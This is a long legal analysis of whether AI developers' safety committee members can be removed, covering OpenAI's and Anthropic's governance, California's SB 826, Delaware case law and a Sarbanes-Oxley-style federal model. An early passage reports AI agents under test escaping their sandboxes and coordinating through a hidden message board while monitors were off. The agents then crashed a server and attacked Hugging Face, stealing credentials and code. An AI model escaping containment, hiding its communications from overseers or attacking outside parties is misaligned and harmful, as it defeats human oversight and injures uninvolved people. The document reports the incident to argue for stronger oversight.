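Most of what the public knows about the committee's decisions comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had held up others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who had opposed the restructuring, quoted this testimony in a largely critical report on OpenAI's compliance and accepted it as evidence that the committee could delay releases.

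Kolter had used the power and was still chair in September 2026, but that is weak evidence that the post is secure. OpenAI went along with each request, and the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. A two-week wait for more test results might do OpenAI almost no harm. A harder test would be blocking the release of a flagship model just before a competitor released its own, and there is no public sign that the committee has ever done this.

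The events of summer 2026 raised a different problem. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. In May a team noticed that AI agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later.

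The agents then got out again, and about 700 of them spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. It later acknowledged that its monitors for reading models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain asked whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, and found no public answer. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it probably had the authority to stop the tests. But its best-defined power is over releases, and the agents did their damage before any release. For-cause protection would not have helped a member who never heard about the message board. A law protecting members' tenure would need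 to be accompanied by a duty to report such incidents to the committee within days.

The campaign also doubts that the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee a company with thousands of staff. The nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive either. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and gives the nonprofit's board the final say if they disagree, so the committee could get more help if the board were willing to use that power.

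Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to see the nonprofit's role differently. When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaker. This makes some sense because the people who understand the models work at the company. It also means the committee relies on information from the people whose work it checks.

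The critics' complaint that bears most on removal is that the two boards are nearly the same. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit is also a director of the company, so the people who would vote on dismissing him are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance", and a nonprofit board that never saw the business from inside might well make worse decisions about it. The agreements address the conflict by requiring yearly training on which duties directors owe to which board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI features as a customer on its website.

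The nonprofit has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this interest could bias the committee towards speed. OpenAI says the stake links the nonprofit's resources to the value the company creates. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but a director who sincerely wants to spend it on curing diseases might still find a delay hard to accept.

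The agreements required OpenAI to appoint, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not named one by September. The appointment would give Kolter an ally with no seat on the company's board, but it would also make him easier to replace. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. While Kolter is the only director who meets that condition, a majority that wanted to replace him would first have to recruit an outsider or move a colleague off the company's board. If a second director met it, the majority could change the chair the same day.

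### Anthropic's trust and its founders

According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, its safety and risk committee is a committee of the company's own board, which is the form the White House Accord calls for. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders have 50.1% of the vote on other matters.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares, so under the rule for class-elected directors, only the trust can remove its directors without cause. The trustees could do so for any reason, including that a committee member was too strict or not strict enough.

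The trust doesn't control the committee directly, however, because the board chooses the committee's members. Suppose Anthropic had seven directors, four of them elected by the trust, and the committee blocked a model's release. If one of the four sided with the other three directors, that majority could replace the committee's members the same day. The trust could then replace that director, and the new majority could restore the committee, but the company might have released the model by then. A charter clause that let only the trust's directors vote on the committee's membership would prevent this.

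A committee member whom the trust did not elect would be less secure, because directors outside the trust's majority depend on the ordinary vote, where the founders have 50.1%. If the board were unclassified, the founders could vote together to remove such a director without giving a reason. They would need cause to remove one of the trust's directors, though their 50.1% would probably be enough votes to do it. The founders would then have to defend their reasons in court, and *Campbell v. Loew's* suggests that a good-faith refusal to approve a model would not be cause.

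The founders could also try to change the charter, but they would need the support of a board on which the trust chose most of the members. They would normally also need the trust's consent to take away any of its special rights. Under a process mentioned in Anthropic's 2023 announcement, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement. If that process still exists and depends on total votes, the founders could not use it alone with 50.1%, but they could block anyone else from using it.

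Anthropic's filings also describe a later move to a classified board. Directors on such a board can normally be removed only for cause, a protection neither company has offered so far. This limit would bind the founders, and also the trust unless the charter kept the trust's right to remove its directors at will.

If the trust keeps its right to remove its directors without cause, only the directors elected by ordinary shareholders gain protection. If it gives up that right, all the directors could serve terms of up to three years, and nobody could remove them early without cause. The trust then couldn't act quickly against a director who had begun to favor the company's commercial interests, which is the main reason it might need the power. In either case, the board could still take a director off the committee.

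### Whether the power is limited or only moved

The table shows who can end each kind of service. It is based on OpenAI's 2016 bylaws for the nonprofit and on the assumption that Anthropic's board is not yet classified.

| Post | Who can end it | Is a reason needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee member | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | No |
| OpenAI nonprofit director | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | No |
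| OpenAI company director | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of shareholder votes within the yearly limit | No for the nonprofit |
| Anthropic committee member | A majority of the company's board | No, unless the company's own rules require one |
| Anthropic director elected by the trust | The trust, or probably all shareholders together | No for the trust, yes for shareholders |
| Anthropic director elected by ordinary shareholders | A majority of ordinary votes, which the founders hold | No |

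Both companies have changed who can remove members of their safety committees, but they haven't limited the power to remove them. A majority of OpenAI's nonprofit board can dismiss a member for delaying a model, as can a majority of Anthropic's board, without showing misconduct or waiting for the member's term to end.

Some limits on removal exist elsewhere in the two structures. OpenAI's shareholders can remove only a third of the company's directors in a year, though this protects the company's board and not the committee. The chair of OpenAI's committee must come from outside the company's board, which slows a replacement at least until a second eligible director arrives. The nonprofit's directors must use their powers for its mission, and an attorney general can sue them if they don't. A classified board at Anthropic would be the strongest limit, because it could stop even the trust from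 removing a director without cause.

It may be better to give the power to remove committee members to a trust or nonprofit than to limit that power, because the trust or nonprofit can replace a stubborn or incompetent member at once. It can also protect a careful member from an impatient founder, if its own judgement is sound and it doesn't depend on the company's profits. Shareholders may find this easier to accept than a rule that stops everyone from removing members.

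Moving the power of removal away from shareholders only works if the new holder is independent of the company, and OpenAI's is hardly independent. Anthropic's trustees look better placed because they have no financial stake, but they choose their own successors, and shareholders can't easily correct them if they choose badly.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups. A legislature that modeled the committee on OpenAI's or Anthropic's would need to add a rule on removal that binds whoever chooses the members, whether that is a nonprofit, a trust or the company's own board. If the rule restricted only shareholders, OpenAI could comply without changing how its committee members lose their seats.

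## One state regulates another state's boards: California's law on women directors

California is a natural place to write a rule on removing safety committee members, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their head offices there. Its Senate Bill 826 of 2018 required listed companies with head offices in California to have women directors, even if they were incorporated in another state such as Delaware. A Los Angeles court blocked the law in 2022 because it classified people by sex, which a safety committee law would not do. The founder's main argument against a safety committee law would be that only Delaware may regulate a Delaware company's board. No court in the Senate Bill 826 cases answered that argument in writing.

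### What SB 826 required

The law, reprinted in full in the federal appeals court ruling *Meland v. Weber* (9th Cir. 2021), required every covered company to have at least one woman on its board by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, a board of five needed two women, and a board of six or more needed three. A company could comply by adding seats, so it did not have to remove any men.

SB 826 covered companies that listed shares on a major American exchange and gave a head office in California in their annual reports. A safety law that copied this definition would miss any developer that had not yet listed its shares. SB 826 applied to companies incorporated outside California "to the exclusion of the law of the jurisdiction" that had incorporated them. Bishop remarked in *California Enacts Novel Female Board Quota Legislation* that the bill's brevity hid how many questions it raised.

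Stating the override openly was still sensible, because courts do not readily infer one. DLA Piper (2025) describes *Ezrasons v. Rudd*, in which Ezrasons, a corporation that held shares in the English company Barclays, sued Barclays's directors in New York. Ezrasons argued that two New York statutes displaced the internal affairs doctrine. New York's highest court disagreed in May 2025, applied English law and held that Ezrasons had no right to sue.

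California's Secretary of State could fine a company $100,000 for a first violation of SB 826 and $300,000 for each later one. Each required board seat not held by a woman counted as a violation, so a company three women short would have paid at most $900,000 a year. A frontier AI developer could easily afford to pay that instead of complying.

Under SB 826, shareholders could still vote out a woman director without giving a reason, and the law gave her no claim to reinstatement. A seat counted as filled if a woman had held it for any part of the calendar year. A company could therefore remove its only woman director on 2 January and owe no fine until the following year. If a safety committee law contained the same rule, the founder could dismiss all three members in January and release models without a committee until December.

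California never fined anyone under the law before the court blocked it, but boards still changed. The law firm Freshfields found that 99% of the state's public companies had at least one woman director in 2022, and 66% had three or more. It is unclear how much of this was due to SB 826, because large investors were pressing for the same change and the Nasdaq exchange had adopted its own diversity rule. Companies also had little reason to resist adding a director, whereas a founder racing a competitor would have a strong reason to resist a committee that could stop a release. A law on safety committees therefore could not rely as much on voluntary compliance.

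### Why the courts blocked it

Legal Newsline's *Judge* counted five lawsuits over SB 826 and a related law, AB 979. AB 979, passed in 2020, required boards to include directors who were from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups or who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender.

Three taxpayers brought the lawsuit that stopped SB 826. California lets taxpayers sue to prevent illegal public spending, and in *Crest v. Padilla* (2022) the Los Angeles County Superior Court allowed their suit even though the state had fined nobody and had no plans to. Opponents of a safety committee law could sue in the same way before the state had enforced it against any developer.

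The judge held that SB 826 violated the equal protection clause of California's constitution. Because the law classified people by sex, she applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest, is necessary and is narrowly tailored. California said it was correcting discrimination, helping the economy and protecting public pensions. She found that the legislature's actual aim was equal numbers of men and women on boards. The state could not identify any company that had unlawfully rejected a particular woman, and its studies did not show that women directors caused companies to perform better. The legislature had also failed to consider alternatives, such as a stronger discrimination law for board appointments.

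Federal courts treated the law more favorably. Creighton Meland owned shares in OSI Systems, a Delaware company with its head office in California and seven men on its board. He sued, arguing that SB 826 pressed him to discriminate by sex when he voted for directors. The trial judge dismissed his case because the law imposed duties on companies, not shareholders, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in June 2021. The trial judge then refused to suspend the law. Cooley's *Federal Court Holds Unconstitutional California's Board Diversity Statute* (2023) explains that sex classifications face a milder test under the federal constitution than under California's, and that the judge thought California had plenty of evidence of discrimination.

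The federal ruling could not restore SB 826, because the Los Angeles judgment rested on California's constitution. Milstead (2022), in *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law*, notes that the order bars enforcement of the entire law, including a disclosure duty that the judge did not specifically discuss. California appealed, and a stay suspended the order until the appeals court ended the stay later that year. The appeal was still pending in June 2023. Cooley PubCo's *Crest v. Padilla*, a law firm's running record of the case, listed no decision on the appeal by the end of June 2026, so the order is probably still in force.

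A safety committee law would not face strict scrutiny, because it would classify people by their job and not by sex or race. A court would ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason for it. But evidence supporting the law could matter under other parts of the constitution. The Los Angeles judge noted that the legislature had not seen the opinions of the state's main experts when it passed SB 826. California would benefit from collecting evidence before passing a committee law, including testimony from people whom developers had overruled or dismissed.

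### The argument that only Delaware may decide

The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment, a Texas membership group, raised the internal affairs doctrine against both diversity laws in 2021. A federal trial judge dismissed that claim at a hearing, without a written opinion. In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 979 as a racial quota and mentioned the dismissal only in its history of the case. California can cite the dismissal as a rejection of the argument, but it doesn't bind other courts and gives them no reasoning to follow.

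Nobody made the argument in the Los Angeles court. The Ninth Circuit considered only whether Meland could sue, though it used Delaware law to decide whether the claim belonged to him or to OSI. Predicting how a court would treat a safety committee law requires looking at four older cases, most of them about takeovers.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its best-known description of the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), where it said that only one state should regulate a company's internal affairs, since the company might otherwise face conflicting demands. The case concerned an Illinois law that required anyone bidding for certain companies to register the bid with the state, which could block it as unfair. The law could apply to a company incorporated and based elsewhere if people in Illinois held 10% of its shares. The Court struck it down because its burden on interstate commerce outweighed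 its small benefit to Illinois. The state defended the law as a regulation of companies' internal affairs, but the Court replied that a sale of shares to a bidder was not an internal affair, and that Illinois had no interest in the internal affairs of other states' companies anyway.

In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Supreme Court let Indiana restrict voting rights in companies incorporated there, even though this made takeovers by out-of-state bidders harder. A buyer whose holding passed certain thresholds, the lowest of them 20%, could not vote the new shares unless the other shareholders agreed. The Court reasoned that each company would still be subject to only one state's voting rules, as long as each state regulated only the companies it had incorporated. That reasoning supports a Delaware law protecting safety committees at Delaware companies, but it weakens the case for California's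 law, which also applied to companies incorporated in other states.

The Delaware Supreme Court took the doctrine further in *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987). McDermott, an engineering group, had reorganised so that a Panamanian company became the parent of its Delaware company. Panamanian law allowed the Delaware subsidiary to vote the shares it held in its parent, which Delaware law would have prohibited. The court applied Panamanian law and held that the federal constitution requires states to respect the doctrine in all but the rarest cases. It reasoned that directors and shareholders need to know in advance which law governs them.

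Eighteen years later, in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the same court refused to apply a California law to a Delaware company. Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies parts of California law to companies incorporated elsewhere that do most of their business in the state and have mostly Californian shareholders. Examen, a Delaware company that ran its business from California, had agreed to a merger. VantagePoint, an investment fund that owned most of Examen's preferred shares, wanted to stop it. Under section 2115, the preferred shareholders would have voted separately, and VantagePoint could have blocked the merger. The court instead applied Delaware law, which counted ordinary and preferred shares together, and the merger went ahead.

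Section 2115 also covers the removal of directors, so California has claimed for decades to control how shareholders remove them at some Delaware companies, though the section exempts companies listed on the main exchanges. California's rule would not help a safety committee, because it generally lets shareholders remove directors without cause, as Delaware's does. A new law would have to change that rule and apply the changed rule to Delaware companies.

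California's courts have been more willing to enforce section 2115. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a state appeals court used it to impose cumulative voting on a Utah company whose business was mainly in California. California judges still generally accept the internal affairs doctrine. Allen Matkins' *Court Applies Internal Affairs Doctrine Even Though Statute Refers Only To Directors* quotes a 2012 ruling that another section of the code adopts the doctrine, but argues that this is only partly true. Courts make an exception for some retaliation claims, as in *Lidow v. Superior Court*, which involved a dismissed chief executive. In a removal dispute, the founder would therefore prefer a Delaware court and the committee members a California one.

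### What the pork case changed

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it easier for states to defend laws with effects outside their borders. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

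All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Illinois law in *MITE* was different because it directly regulated deals that could take place wholly outside Illinois. California was regulating what shops sold to Californians, and it held Californian farmers to the same standard. The pork producers lost, but six justices accepted that courts may strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits.

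*Ross* weakens the claim that California is barred from passing a law that changes how Delaware companies run their boards, but it doesn't settle what happens when two states' rules contradict each other. A farmer can comply with both Iowa's and California's rules by building a bigger pen, but there would be serious trouble if a director were out of office under Delaware law and still in office under California law.

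SB 826 did not create that kind of contradiction, because Delaware lets shareholders elect women. OSI could follow Delaware's procedures and still meet California's quota. Even if the law had survived, it would therefore have been a weak precedent for a California rule that cancelled a vote Delaware considered valid.

### Cancelling the vote, or blocking the release

Suppose California passes a removal ban that voids any shareholder vote to remove a safety committee member unless a court has found misconduct or neglect. The founder, who holds 60% of the votes, removes the three members from the board by written consent. She asks the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm the removal, while the members ask a court in San Francisco to cancel it.

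The Delaware court would almost certainly follow *VantagePoint* and rule for her. The California court might follow its own state's statute and order reinstatement. Two groups would then claim the same three seats until one ruling prevailed, and the developer's bank and business partners could not be sure which board had the power to sign a contract. States must normally respect each other's final judgments, so the first court to reach one might decide the matter, and Delaware's Court of Chancery is fast. California would have a respectable argument under *Wilson* but would be unlikely to control who sat on the board.

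A release condition would not restrict the founder's vote. It would forbid a developer to offer a frontier model to people in California unless a safety committee with protected members had approved it. If the founder removed a member, Delaware could recognise the removal immediately and nobody would dispute who the directors were, but the company would lack the approval it needed to release the model in California.

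California would be regulating a product sold to its residents, as in *Ross*, and the developer could comply with both states' laws. Delaware already permits several suitable arrangements, such as a classified board, directors elected by a special class of shares, or a panel of outside experts with fixed-term contracts. The condition should let developers choose among these. If it required that directors elected every year be protected from removal without cause, a Delaware company could not comply without changing its board, because such a clause is invalid under *VAALCO*.

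The condition would also need a rule on replacements. Otherwise the founder could remove the three members, appoint three friends who are well protected from removal, and get the model approved the same day. One solution is not to count the new members' approvals until the old members' terms would have ended, unless a court finds that there was cause to remove the old members. The court would then rule on whether the model's approval is valid, not on who sits on the board. The dismissed members would not get their seats back, but the founder would gain nothing from dismissing them.

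That rule may be too harsh if she honestly wanted to replace someone incompetent, since it could block releases for years. The law could let an independent reviewer approve models in the meantime. It would also need to set penalties far larger than those in SB 826, or let courts stop the release, because a developer might be willing to pay $900,000 to launch a month early.

### Objections to a release condition

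The founder would argue that the release condition works as a removal ban, and *Meland* gives her some support. California argued there that SB 826 regulated only companies, and the Ninth Circuit answered that the law could have no effect unless shareholders changed their votes. A release condition would also put pressure on her vote, since she would lose access to a huge market if she removed a member. But the court decided only that a shareholder could sue, and it relied on the special harm of being pushed to discriminate. The condition would not make her vote invalid or expose her to punishment for it. Many ordinary safety laws change how owners run their companies, and under *Ross* that effect alone is a weak ground for objecting to a law.

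The burden on other states is a more serious problem. A developer can withhold a hosted model from one place while selling it elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the European Union a few months later. Withholding a model from a single American state would be harder, because people and businesses constantly cross state lines, and it would be nearly impossible if anyone could download the model's weights. The condition might in practice delay a release nationwide, and a court could weigh that delay against the benefit to Californians. The benefit might be very large if the committee stopped a dangerous model, but the state would need evidence that protecting members makes this more likely.

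California should not ban the model's release everywhere. Such a ban would regulate transactions between a developer and customers in Texas or Japan, which would make it more like the Illinois law in *MITE*. The narrower version also has a gap, because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. California could add a condition on training and testing at sites in the state, though a developer could move that work to a data centre elsewhere.

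Developers might also argue that publishing a model is speech, and that the state may not make them get permission first. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Congress could also preempt the condition, and the proposal to displace state laws on how developers build models would clearly threaten it.

### Moving to Nevada or Texas

A company that disliked California's rules might threaten to reincorporate. Most of the main developers are Delaware companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to their annual reports for 2024, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

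A company could not have escaped SB 826 by reincorporating in another state, because the law applied to companies with their head office in California. A removal ban written the same way would in principle also still apply after reincorporation, although the founder would then defend her vote in a Nevada or Texas court. To escape the ban, she would have to move the head office, which means persuading researchers to leave San Francisco. OpenAI would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consented to moving the head office. A release condition would apply wherever the company was incorporated or had its office, so the company could escape it only by no longer offering the model in California.

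Nevada law might even leave the founder worse off. Section 78.335 of the state's statutes requires two-thirds of the voting power to remove a director, though it does not require cause. With 60%, she could remove a director on her own in Delaware, but in Nevada she would need other shareholders to join her. She could still replace the directors at the next annual meeting if the whole board stood for election then. If the company had a classified board, an investor with 67% would be better off in Nevada than in Delaware, because Nevada does not require cause even for such boards.

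Texas's default rule is closer to Delaware's. Under section 21.409 of its Business Organizations Code, a majority of the shares can remove a director with or without cause, though directors on a classified board can normally be removed only for cause. But a company's governing documents can override the Texas rule, so a Texas developer could probably adopt the clause that failed in *VAALCO* and protect safety directors who stand for election every year. The founder could also choose Texas and leave the clause out.

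Reincorporation is more useful for avoiding a law passed by Delaware itself, because a founder with a friendly board could move the company to another state. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier to defend by applying its most lenient standard of review to Tripadvisor's plan to reincorporate in Nevada.

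## Congress orders a board committee: the Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies, whichever state incorporated them, to have an audit committee of independent directors who hire and oversee the outside auditor. Congress could similarly require every listed AI developer to have a safety committee that its board could not dissolve. But the Act left shareholders free to remove audit committee members without giving a reason.

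The Act followed accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Enron already had an audit committee, because the New York Stock Exchange had required one since the late 1970s. But Enron was paying one member of that committee, the British politician John Wakeham, $6,000 a month for consulting. Congress therefore focused on who could sit on the committee and what it controlled.

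### What the committee controls

Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sets out the details. The current text, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, requires every member to be a director and independent of the company. A member may not take any fee from the company except for serving on the board and its committees, and a consulting fee paid to the member's spouse counts as a fee to the member. Nobody who controls the company can be a member. The founder with 60% of the votes could not sit on the committee, and neither could her employees. An old friend of hers who took no money from the company might still qualify, because the rule does not test for personal loyalty.

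The committee chooses the auditor, sets its pay and settles disagreements between the auditor and management, and the auditor reports directly to the committee. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate to pay them and the auditor.

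A safety committee could use each of these powers. It could choose the outside testers instead of leaving the choice to executives eager to release a model. Through an anonymous channel, OpenAI's committee might have learned early about the message board the company's agents were using. A budget the committee controlled would help part-time directors who have no staff. But an audit committee cannot stop the company from selling a product. A safety committee that could hold back a flagship model would give shareholders a much stronger reason to remove its members.

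### A condition of listing

In Section 301, now subsection (m) of the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, Congress directed the SEC to make a rule barring stock exchanges from listing the shares of any company without a proper audit committee. No official appoints or approves the committee's members. The SEC adopted the rule in April 2003, in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, and most listed companies had to comply by the end of October 2004.

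Delisting is harsh and hurts shareholders who did nothing wrong, so a company first gets a chance to fix a breach. It must tell the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a serious breach. A newly listed company needs one independent audit committee member at the start, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

Anthropic had to meet these requirements when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some other governance rules. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reported that Anthropic used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Rule 10A-3 has no exemption for controlled companies,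 so she could not sit on the audit committee.

No federal rule requires Anthropic to have a safety and risk committee. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's board could abolish the committee if the company's own rules allowed it, but it must keep an audit committee while its shares are listed. A statute modelled on section 301 would require it to keep a safety committee too.

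The Sarbanes-Oxley model would not cover developers that have not listed their shares. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still unlisted in December, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company that can raise that much without an exchange can postpone listing to avoid a committee it doesn't want. Sam Altman had already said that OpenAI would not rush to go public, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026).

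The gap matters because a model is no less dangerous when its developer is unlisted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at a time when Rule 10A-3 did not apply to OpenAI. Congress could close the gap by imposing the duty on companies that develop or sell frontier models, with revenue and spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act.

### No term and no protection from removal

Rule 10A-3 sets no term for audit committee members and lists no grounds for removing them. Its only provision about staying on the committee covers members who stop being independent for reasons outside their control. An exchange may let such a member stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever is shorter. This provision excuses the member's failure to meet the independence test but does not stop anyone from removing the member.

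Suppose the chair of an audit committee refuses to accept the founder's accounts. If the charter lets shareholders act by written consent, the founder can remove the chair from the board and elect another independent director the same day, and the company will still comply with the rule. The board could instead take the chair off the committee but leave her on the board. The rule gives her no right to a hearing or reinstatement. It also sets no maximum size for the committee, so the board could add friendlier members who pass the independence test.

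Publicity gives an audit committee member some protection. Other SEC rules require a listed company to disclose a director's removal within four business days, and investors may sell their shares if an audit committee chair leaves suddenly. Announcing the removal of a safety committee member might embarrass an AI developer, but investors who wanted a faster release might welcome the news.

In the same Act, Congress gave for-cause protection to members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a new regulator of auditors, so it knew how to write such protection. It had little reason to give the same protection to audit committees. Their job is to protect shareholders from managers who falsify the accounts, and shareholders would gain nothing from being unable to dismiss committee members. Consistent with this purpose, an instruction attached to Rule 10A-3 preserves any right shareholders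 have under state law to vote on matters such as the choice of auditor, and describes the rule as dividing responsibility between the committee and management.

A safety committee would partly protect outsiders from the shareholders, who would therefore have the strongest reason to weaken it. Copying section 301 would stop the company from abolishing the committee or denying it funding, but shareholders could still dismiss its members.

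### The compliance officer only the board can remove

Another SEC rule does limit removal, though it protects an officer, not a director. Rule 38a-1 requires every mutual fund to have a chief compliance officer, who runs the fund's procedures for obeying securities law. Only the fund's board can remove this officer, and a majority of the independent directors must vote for removal (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The officer's appointment and pay require the same approval, so the fund's managers cannot punish the officer by cutting his salary.

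If a fund had nine directors, five of them independent, removing the officer would take five votes, including at least three from independent directors. The four insiders could not remove the officer even if two independent directors joined them. But the rule does not require a reason, so a sufficient majority could remove the officer just because they personally disliked him. The rule also sets no fixed term and does not provide for reinstatement.

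Regulators have used similar rules elsewhere in finance. Dealers in certain derivatives can remove a chief compliance officer only if a majority of their directors approve. Swap data repositories, which store records of derivatives trades, need their board's approval and must also notify the regulator, according to FindLaw. A similar notice from an AI developer would be useful because a regulator could ask questions while the dismissed person's objections to a model were still recent.

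Protecting an officer interferes less with shareholders' power than protecting a director, because shareholders do not normally vote on officers. Section 142 of Delaware's statute leaves officers' terms to the bylaws and the board. A federal rule on dismissing a chief safety officer would limit the chief executive and the board, while shareholders would keep every vote they have under section 141(k). They could still replace the directors, and the new directors could dismiss the officer, so the rule would delay shareholders who thought the officer incompetent but would not permanently stop them.

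For the same reason, the rule would give little protection against the founder with 60%. She could replace the independent directors with people who passed the independence test but agreed with her, and they could approve the dismissal immediately. Rule 38a-1 works best when no single shareholder can replace the directors. At a company with a controlling founder, a chief safety officer would need either a rule requiring cause for dismissal or independent directors who were hard to remove.

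An officer also has less authority than a committee. The board normally supervises officers and can reverse their decisions, so a safety officer's refusal to release a model would last only as long as the directors supported it. A law could let the refusal stand until the safety committee reviewed it. That would avoid giving one employee an unlimited veto, but the safeguard would again depend on the committee's independence.

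### What Congress would have to write

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and this power almost certainly covers an AI developer that sells its models across the country. In *American Power & Light v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the SEC reorganise electricity holding companies, including those whose structure distributed voting power unfairly among shareholders, and even order companies to dissolve. Requiring cause to remove three directors is mild by comparison. The law would govern a business that plainly engages in commerce, although the founder could argue that choosing directors is not itself commerce.

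A federal agency has much less room to act without clear instructions from Congress. The SEC learned this after General Motors announced in 1984 that it would issue shares with half a vote each. The New York Stock Exchange required one vote per share, but it did not enforce that rule against General Motors and later asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC responded in 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing a company that took away or reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, even if the shareholders had approved the change.

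The SEC's authority was already in dispute. Dingell (1988), a senior congressman, told the agency's chairman that it could impose such a rule, while leaders of the Senate banking committee thought it could not. In June 1990 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990). An adviser to institutional investors called the decision "a dark day in corporate governance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (1990).

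The SEC had relied on a section of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act that lets it change exchanges' rules to further the Act's purposes, which it argued included fair voting by shareholders. The court replied that Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to receive honest information before they voted, and had not tried to decide how much voting power each should have. If the SEC could control voting power through listing rules, it could create a federal corporate law by threatening to cut companies off from the stock market. The court mentioned independent audit committees as another subject that states had traditionally governed. It said that an agency that wanted to go further "must turn to Congress".

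Twelve years later Congress passed section 301, which expressly ordered the SEC to use listing rules to require independent audit committees. The court had objected to the SEC acting on vague statutory language, not to federal control of company boards. Section 301 is clear enough to authorize rules on independence, but it doesn't mention removal, so the SEC could not safely add for-cause protection to Rule 10A-3 on its own.

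The ruling also shows why the FRONTIER Act's reference to "internal governance practices" would be a poor basis for protecting safety committee members. The D.C. Circuit assumed it should defer to the SEC's reading of an unclear statute, and the SEC still lost. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so such a case would now be harder for an agency to win.

A badly prepared rule might not survive a legal challenge, even if the agency has clear authority to issue it. In 2011 the same court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because the agency had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits, as Mongone describes in *Business Roundtable*. An agency writing a rule to protect safety committee members would have to estimate how often they would stop a dangerous model and how much mistaken delays would cost, with very little evidence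 on either. Congress doesn't have to make these estimates before it passes a statute, so putting the protection in the statute itself would be safer.

The statute should state that its limits on removal apply despite any state law or company charter. This would preempt Delaware's section 141(k) for safety committee members and leave it in force for every other director. The rest of the statute could use the same definition of cause and the same court procedure as a Delaware amendment would.

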